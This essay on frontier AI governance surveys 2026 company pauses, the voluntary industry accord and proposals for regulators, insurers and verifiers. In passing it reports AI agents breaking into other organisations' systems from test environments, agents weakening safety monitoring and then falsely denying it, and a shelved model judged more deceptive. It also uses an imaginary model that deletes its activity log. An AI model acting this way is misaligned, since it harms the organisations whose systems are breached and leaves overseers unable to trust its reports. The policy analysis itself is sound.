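OpenAI has halted its own work more than once. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra.

The second pause followed the 20 September incident, in which the model exploited a configuration error, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and it added two independent barriers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also barred internet access for all frontier training.

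OpenAI now has a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to decide, which probably took up much of the two and a half hours in September. OpenAI has tried to shorten the decision time too, by having its systems automatically stop a job when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

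Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for self-governance, because OpenAI gave up a launch over a defect that customers might not have noticed for some time.

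### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside an AI company. They can follow the work as it happens and ask about things nobody thought to mention.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members this kind of access, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

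OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Four groups with different methods may find more problems than one would, but an agreed scope could exclude the areas where the problems are. Delays matter too, because a warning published after a launch cannot affect the decision to launch.

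The comparison with bank examiners makes both arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot refuse the examiner access. METR can publish what it finds, but it needs the companies' consent to get access.

### What the six companies signed

The accord of 29 September, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the closest thing the United States has to an official statement of this position. The two-page document starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

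Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. It must give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults, and it must have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls. An independent board committee must receive reports from all these people and make sure the company deals with the problems they find.

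This resembles the way large companies check their accounts. It is sensible because someone other than the people who run a control makes the final judgment on whether it works, and bad news can reach the board without going through the managers responsible for it.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, the accord creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who put AI to bad use, but this does not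 address companies that neglect their controls.

The companies choose their own auditors. The published accounts of the text mention no duty to make an auditor's findings public, to warn the victims of an incident or to stop a dangerous training run. They also do not mention the theft of model weights. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and no Chinese developer signed either.

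The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also presented the accord as only a start.

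### How companies kept their earlier promises

American developers had made promises of this sort before. In July 2023 seven of them agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included having staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, and protecting unreleased model weights. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then available.

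Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring scheme to grade the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences, but they could publish an auditor's conclusion without revealing the layout of their networks. Without that kind of disclosure, neither customers nor the government can tell which companies are careless, so careless companies don't lose business.

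OpenAI's high score shows the limits of such studies. A year after the study, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The study measured whether companies had kept their 2023 promises, which had little to do with containing agents.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI began treating the episode as a security incident on 5 July, and on 26 August it published a report that called it a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced their own reports.

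Some of OpenAI's staff had been worried for months. Duball cites a New York Times investigation, based partly on company emails, which found that employees had raised concerns about model security without effect. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. This damages the argument from knowledge more than the breach itself does, because the company had people who understood the danger and did not act on what they knew.

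The delay in a second case is harder to excuse. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In those three months the government had no reason to look for missing data or fix the weakness, which an attacker could also have found.

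By Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A few days later, the company described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Both cases are awkward for OpenAI because it relies on monitoring at every stage up to launch.

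OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese financial news report. That number does not measure how serious the activity was, because one incident can involve many organisations and some of the contact may have been trivial.

Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed an incident during testing.

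### Do the pauses show self-correction?

A defender of self-governance can see the same events as rapid learning. In July OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems. In September the monitoring system caught a model within minutes, and the only reported consequence was a question to a chatbot. The company then gave up 11 days of training on its best models and shelved a product shortly before launch, all without a regulator's order.

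OpenAI has also made concealment harder for itself. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company says it looks for incidents itself instead of waiting for staff reports, and investigates failed safeguards even when they caused no harm. A developer that expected punishment for every admission might look less carefully, which is a reason to leave room for voluntary disclosure.

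The improvement in containment seems real, but OpenAI made its largest changes after it had harmed somebody else. Learning this way is tolerable only while the accidents stay small. If the first failure shut down a hospital network, patients would suffer before the company learned from it. The policy also promises disclosure only where it is possible and appropriate, and the company decides when that is. Constantin reports that companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them, which is a reason to doubt that they always decide well.

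The company also decided for itself when training was safe to resume. It restarted on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Even after two pauses and months of repairs, outsiders with good access were finding problems that the company's own experts had missed.

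OpenAI was also under legal and public pressure when it corrected itself. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fitted California's law and the European code. By the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was also facing anger in Australia and the prospect of new legislation. Nobody can tell from this record how the company would have behaved without such pressure, or whether a developer with less money and less public attention would have stopped at all. OpenAI's pauses also did not oblige its competitors to stop.

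The companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons for them to operate the controls. An outside body is unlikely to read every log or halt a run in 35 seconds, but it could require a company to be able to do both, check that it can, and set a deadline for telling victims. Expertise gives a company no special claim to decide how long Australia should wait to hear about a breach of Australian systems.

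OpenAI takes much the same view. Lehane complains that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks for democratically accountable standards with independent verification. Lehane also wants the law to require prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data. In the meantime, OpenAI offers to work with other laboratories on common monitoring standards, with or without government support.

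## The case for an industry-funded body under government oversight

OpenAI's call for independent verification leaves open who would do the verifying. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave a detailed answer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which polices them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

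### What Hassabis proposed

The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, whose models anyone can download. Most of the money would probably come from industry. Hassabis wants a large budget because the body would have to compete with AI companies for researchers and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. The federal government would oversee the body, whose staff would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security.

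The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". California and the EU look mainly at the amount of computing used in training, a measure that can miss a small but unusually capable model. Hassabis's rule would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and would exempt everything below the thresholds. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep strong internal cybersecurity and spend enough on safety research.

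At first, labs would voluntarily share each model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a developer can tune a model to a test it knows. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a familiar biology test, but the model might still answer the same questions when they are reworded. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter at first.

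The body could also become stricter if the danger grew, even "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". The proposal gives this only half a sentence, but it deserves more attention because, in Gan's model of the AI race, a common rule on speed did far more to prevent catastrophe than extra safety research alone. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or how they would enforce it.

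### Why put it outside government?

The government's testing center is short of money and permanent leadership. A private body funded by industry could offer salaries closer to those at AI companies and buy enough computing power to test large groups of agents. It could also replace an outdated test within weeks. A federal agency that writes binding rules usually has to publish a draft, collect and answer comments, and then defend the result in court.

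Companies also want predictable rules. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called these interventions excessive. US officials already intervene in releases, but without agreed tests or a fixed timetable, so developers cannot tell in advance what would satisfy them.

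Holding all developers to the same review would also make careful ones less likely to lose customers to hasty ones. Exclusion from the American market would cost most companies far more than the safeguards, so the compulsory stage could work even if each company would rather leave the effort to its rivals. The voluntary stage would help only companies willing to cooperate that wanted assurance that the others would too.

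Claims Journal reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised Hassabis's recommendations. Musk and Altman rarely agree, so their shared support is a good sign for the proposal's chances. It is weaker evidence that the body would protect the public, because the body would have to restrain these same executives.

### One model's path through the review

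Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and plans to launch it in 30 days. Heron scores above the benchmark thresholds, so it counts as a frontier model. A specialised model that knew a great deal about viruses but did badly at everything else might have scored below the thresholds and avoided the review, depending on which benchmarks the body had chosen.

The developer shares Heron with the body, but Hassabis does not specify what sharing involves. If the testers get only the customer version, they can learn how well its safeguards hold, but they would need a version with the safeguards removed to learn what a thief could do with the weights.

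In the company's own tests, Heron broke into one of ten practice networks. The body's testers try it on ten networks that the developer has never seen, and it breaks into six. During one attempt it also deletes the log of what it has done, so it fails the body's test.

In the voluntary stage, the developer could launch Heron anyway. Hassabis does not propose that the body tell the public about a failed test, or that it warn the makers of software in which a model has found flaws. In the compulsory stage, the developer could not deploy Heron in the United States, but the proposal has no procedure for an appeal or a retest. If repairs took ten weeks and the tests changed every quarter, Heron might face different tests when it was resubmitted. The proposal also does not mention a limited release to vetted security specialists, which might be the best use of a model that is good at finding flaws.

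Meanwhile, the developer could launch Heron in any country that allowed it. If it published the weights abroad, Americans could download them. It could also use Heron internally, because the review covers models headed for release. For the same reason, the review would probably have missed the agent that attacked Hugging Face. Hassabis's plan also gives theft little attention, since the body would only encourage strong internal security. The plan would do most about misuse by customers and least about stolen weights and models that escape during development.

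### The White House version

The Trump administration was working on a similar plan. Claims Journal reports that by 20 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set the standards alongside AI companies. The plan's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. The SEC has long supervised a self-regulatory organisation, but its field is securities, not testing AI models.

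David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, was the main opponent of such schemes. Lawfare reports that he had "derailed" an earlier executive order in May by calling the president on the morning of the signing. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers down and let China take the lead. According to Tech Policy Press, he remained worried even after officials rewrote that draft to forbid mandatory licensing, while Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director saw a national security emergency. Hassabis's plan supports part of Sacks's concern, because Hassabis openly intends voluntary review to become compulsory.

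Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. It stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At the end of September the White House chose the voluntary accord, and Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

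Trump promised some oversight of the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports a plan for a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes a ten-person board. Days later, Trump created a task force led by four government officials.

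Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They would have little information to work with, because no company has to publish its audit results (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*).

By early December the administration had not announced a self-regulatory organisation, though pressure for new rules had grown. Surveys before the November midterm elections found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stricter regulation (Alexis, 2026, *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since renewed their calls for lawmakers and the industry to rein in AI development (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*).

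### Companies that insure each other

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a different kind of industry body, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, which would make them pay for each other's accidents. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

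As a hypothetical example, suppose the mutual's engineers put the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim at 1% for a careful member and 3% for a careless one. Expected claims are then $20 million and $60 million a year. If premiums match them, the careless member can save $40 million a year by becoming careful, so it will buy safeguards that cost $30 million.

Suppose one member faces a $2 billion claim when the fund holds $800 million. The members would have to pay the other $1.2 billion, or $200 million each if they split it equally. That gives five companies a strong reason to inspect the sixth before anything goes wrong. After an incident, their engineers could read the logs, find the cause and recommend a repair, and the mutual could raise the premium of a member that refused to make it. Engineers who build similar systems would be harder to fool than a judge or an ordinary insurer.

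Shared liability could have a similar effect even if no mutual existed at first. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would tie each AI company's finances to its peers' accidents. This would enlarge the fund for victims and might push the companies to set up a mutual themselves. Many of the largest American law firms already insure each other this way, even though they compete for clients.

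Ordinary insurers have been slow to take on the risk. A RAND study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson found that most have not declared whether their policies cover AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Developers know more about the danger than insurers do, which is a reason for them to insure each other through a mutual. But six companies make a very small pool. If a single flaw affected all their models, they could all face claims in the same year, when none would have money to spare. Unless the law required insurance, a careful company might also refuse to join because it didn't want to pay for its rivals' losses.

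The mutual also depends on liability. It can charge only for losses that a company would otherwise have to pay, so if victims cannot prove which model harmed them, premiums will be too low to change anyone's behaviour. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* bases the mutual on one of America's oldest insurers, the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 and which encouraged people to build in brick. The fires it insured against were easier to trace than harm from an AI model.

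Kvist, Dattani and Trout all have a business interest in requiring developers to buy insurance, because such a rule could bring business to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Kvist and Dattani are among its founders. Trout is a research fellow there, according to a note in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

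### Licensed private verifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee competing private bodies. Each would certify AI companies that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care. In return, a certified company would be protected from civil lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

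Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and AI may become as basic to everything people do. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, since by most estimates only about half the money reaches them. The protection would not cover a company's own accidents. More than a year before the Hugging Face breach, Ball wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online.

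A verifier would examine the whole company, including models it used only internally, so it could follow Heron after the failed test. Ball prefers this to rules for individual models because developers change their models almost weekly. Older thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. A private body could also help competitors share safety information, which might break antitrust law if they did it directly. A slowdown they agreed among themselves would look even more suspicious.

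Competing verifiers could try different methods side by side, but a company could also shop for the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and a government that authorises verifiers could stop authorising a lax one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that nobody in this arrangement has a financial stake in an accurate verdict. American car insurers, by contrast, fund an institute that rates car safety, and they want its ratings to be right because they pay for the crashes.

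A mutual uses the threat of liability to make companies careful, while Ball's version rewards careful companies by relieving them of part of that liability. If a verifier certified a company by mistake under Ball's version, the victims of misuse would bear the loss. This version might attract more companies, but the government would have to watch the verifiers closely.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that also wants independent verification. In *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution*, Fathom argues that Anthropic handled its hacking model correctly but that nothing obliges the next developer to do the same. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it accepts no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

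### Five design questions

On 23 July 2026, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a FINRA-style body was a reasonable choice and that its success would depend on details not yet decided. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Tabassi was the chief AI adviser of the federal standards institute that houses the testing center, and Duffy is at the Council on Foreign Relations. They raise five questions.

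| Question | What could go wrong | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies pay their own judges, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Fund the standards entirely from outside the industry; let companies pay for shared testing tools; give the evaluations to public-interest institutions |
| National security | The body produces secrets and becomes a target for spies, or avoids sensitive tests and misses dangers | Let a small group with security clearance advise on tests without writing them; separate public ratings, confidential findings and classified details |
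| Legitimacy | Allied governments reject an American industry body; the public distrusts one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality | Reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups; protect funding for assessments of people's rights |
| Access and talent | Companies choose what evaluators see and employ most of the experts | Tie multi-year funding to access, including to internal models; offer scholarships and stable careers, with rules on conflicts of interest |
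| Measurement | Tests become too easy, and results go out of date when a model changes | Certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring; call early results provisional |

The remedy for access would fill the largest gap in Hassabis's plan by letting evaluators examine models that a company uses only internally. Tying access to funding would also stop a company from withdrawing either one after a bad result while taking credit for the other.

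Independence is harder to secure. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They propose keeping industry money away from the standards altogether, which would remove much of the advantage of an industry-funded body. They do not say who would pay instead. Congress could, but the current testing center's budget gives little reason to expect adequate funding.

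A body with access to every company's unreleased models would also be a new weak point, because a spy could target it instead of breaking into five separate developers. Testers could reduce this danger by working on the companies' own computers and never holding the weights, but they would then rely on the companies to give them the right model.

Heron's results illustrate the measurement problem. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, at 95% confidence. The company's one success in ten is consistent with a rate as high as 45%. Part of the gap between the two results could therefore be luck, and a developer that stood to lose a launch would argue that it was. More attempts would narrow the range, but they would require more networks that the developer had never seen. This supports Hassabis's idea of a voluntary trial period and explains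 why Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a company's monitoring than one model on one day.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas accepts that there is a serious case for giving regulatory power to private experts. The argument is that the government has too little expertise and moves slowly, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an arm of the US government. But Frazier warns that advocates may be overlooking constitutional barriers and the recurring failures of audited self-regulation. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

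Whether such a body is constitutional depends largely on who makes the final decisions. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which private boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the court found that expulsion without that review was probably unconstitutional.

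The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan avoids most of this trouble because a company can ignore a verdict it dislikes. The compulsory stage would need an act of Congress. The SEC supervises brokers under a statute, but no statute lets it decide which AI models may be sold, and a president cannot create that power by executive order.

Congress would also have to give a public agency real control over the body's decisions. If failing the hacking tests immediately kept Heron off the market, its developer could argue that a private organisation had closed its business without government review. The agency would need people who could judge whether the tests were sound, but the shortage of such people in government was one of the main reasons for creating a private body.

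## The case for a public authority that can block a release

Congress could give the whole job to a government agency instead of creating a private body and an agency to supervise it. The main argument for this is that a government has powers that companies cannot give one another.

### What only a government can do

A law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, whereas the White House accord covers only its signatories. The president's task force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The task force has no statutory authority, though, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family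 Studies, wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

A government can also demand evidence. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public learned from a newspaper investigation that OpenAI employees had warned about model security, but an authority with subpoena power could have demanded those employees' emails.

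To judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several federal government resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

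Finally, voters can remove a government that handles the problem badly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of those in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily with them. But voters can judge only what they know about. The White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of its voluntary security framework before releasing any specifics to the public. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right asked for its release, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A public authority that kept voters uninformed in this way would be no more accountable than a private one.

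### Amodei's proposal

People who would leave security to the companies worry that an early law would lock in the wrong tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used to share that worry. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026) explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made companies disclose their safety procedures, hoping the disclosures would help legislators write better rules later.

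Amodei changed position after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. In an essay, Amodei argues that serious biological risks may come soon and that disclosure is no longer enough. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to be able to block or reverse a release. Amodei thinks even stricter rules might be necessary if models came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but would not write those rules yet.

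Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything. A company with $100 million to spend would be exempt even if it built a model that was very good at designing viruses. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

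Developers would have to test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. They would publish the results for each new model that was materially more capable or less well protected than their earlier ones. Every six months they would also have to publish a report on overall risk, covering any model in internal use that was substantially riskier than those on sale.

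Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish its own review and say whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Later, the government might do the evaluations itself.

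### When Anthropic's agency could act

Amodei's essay says plainly that the government should be able to block a model. The framework is more tentative and offers legislators a range of options. In the main option, an agency checks the published reports for specific violations, such as failing to publish a required document, hiring an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or giving the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

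The agency could then seek fines, or bar the developer from deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model that customers were already using. Unlike a licence, the framework does not require an evaluator to approve each model before launch. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model between reviews, and the agency would have to respond after the release.

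Anthropic's rules on theft are stricter than California's. Unauthorised copying of a model's weights would count as a critical incident even if no one got hurt, and the developer would have 15 days to report it to the agency. Developers would have to protect their weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and their own staff. They would hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness these people found and how far repairs had progressed.

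The rules on runaway models are weaker. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and harm from hacking if it is serious enough to count as catastrophic. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal, whose direct effects the prime minister called minor, might not have met any of these tests. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to an American agency, and the framework's reporting rule would not have required it to warn the victim.

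### A hazard scale and resident examiners

An unsigned congressional paper from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, begins with the lack of a common measure of AI danger. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Each category or level requires its own safeguards. The paper proposes that the federal standards institute, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies draw up a similar scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check its levels against real incidents.

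For example, a model that could only explain known software flaws might need ordinary monitoring, while one that could break into well-protected systems unaided might have to stay in a sealed facility. A scale like this would also help courts apply Varian's negligence rule, which works better when somebody has written down the standard of care. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect, though, because a model can become much more dangerous when a user connects it to better tools. The agencies would therefore have to keep reassessing models after first classifying them.

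The paper also proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to models and facilities and review the safeguards during development. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work on weapons. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the examiners would be there by law. Such examiners might have heard OpenAI employees' concerns before the attack on Hugging Face.

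The third part covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield a company whose model fails. The paper would require disclosure of known risks and independent testing before use. Contractors could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems. The paper does not propose equivalent penalties for a company that sells a dangerous model to the public, and it gives the examiners no express power to stop a release.

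### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on AI. The blueprint would turn the provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law, then override state rules on the same risks. Large developers would pay for a yearly outside audit. The government's testing center would become a permanent institution, with a director who reports to a cabinet member.

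Once the center had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. The center could recommend safeguards, but OpenAI says the center should not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish both the findings and its response. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

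The blueprint also calls for regular checks by outside assessors the center has certified. They would examine security, internal use of powerful models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI thinks this may be the defining safety problem of the next decade, and admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it.

The incident rule covered only deployed models, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face the next month was mainly a research model. OpenAI later called for mandatory notice when a model under development breaks into someone else's systems, which would close most of this gap. In the second part of its blueprint, OpenAI also asks governments to require businesses that host and use AI models to secure their own systems. A rule aimed only at developers could not require this.

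### How the plans compare

| | Anthropic | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large developers, by computing power and either revenue or spending | Companies building the most advanced models, with no figures given | The most capable models, with thresholds to follow |
| Testers | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | Federal examiners inside the company | The government's center before release; certified assessors and auditors at intervals |
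| Power over releases | Bans on further models and limits on existing ones, perhaps only through a court | None stated | None |
| Penalties | Fines that rise with repeat violations and worldwide revenue | Civil liability and penalties in defence work | Unspecified "enforceable consequences"; no federal use of untested models |
| Start | Outside evaluation within six months of the law | Hazard scale within six months | Compulsory testing when the center is ready |

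Heron, the imaginary model that broke into six of ten practice networks and deleted its log, shows how the plans differ. If OpenAI's center finished its work before launch, it would find the problem and tell the developer how to reduce the risk. The developer could launch anyway, but would have to explain its decision publicly. The congressional paper's examiners might notice the deleted log months earlier, while the company was still training Heron. They could say that the safeguards did not match the hazard level, but the paper does not explain what would happen if the company disagreed.

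Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if the evaluator judged that Heron posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If the evaluator was satisfied but the agency's own experts were not, the agency might have to let Heron stay on the market.

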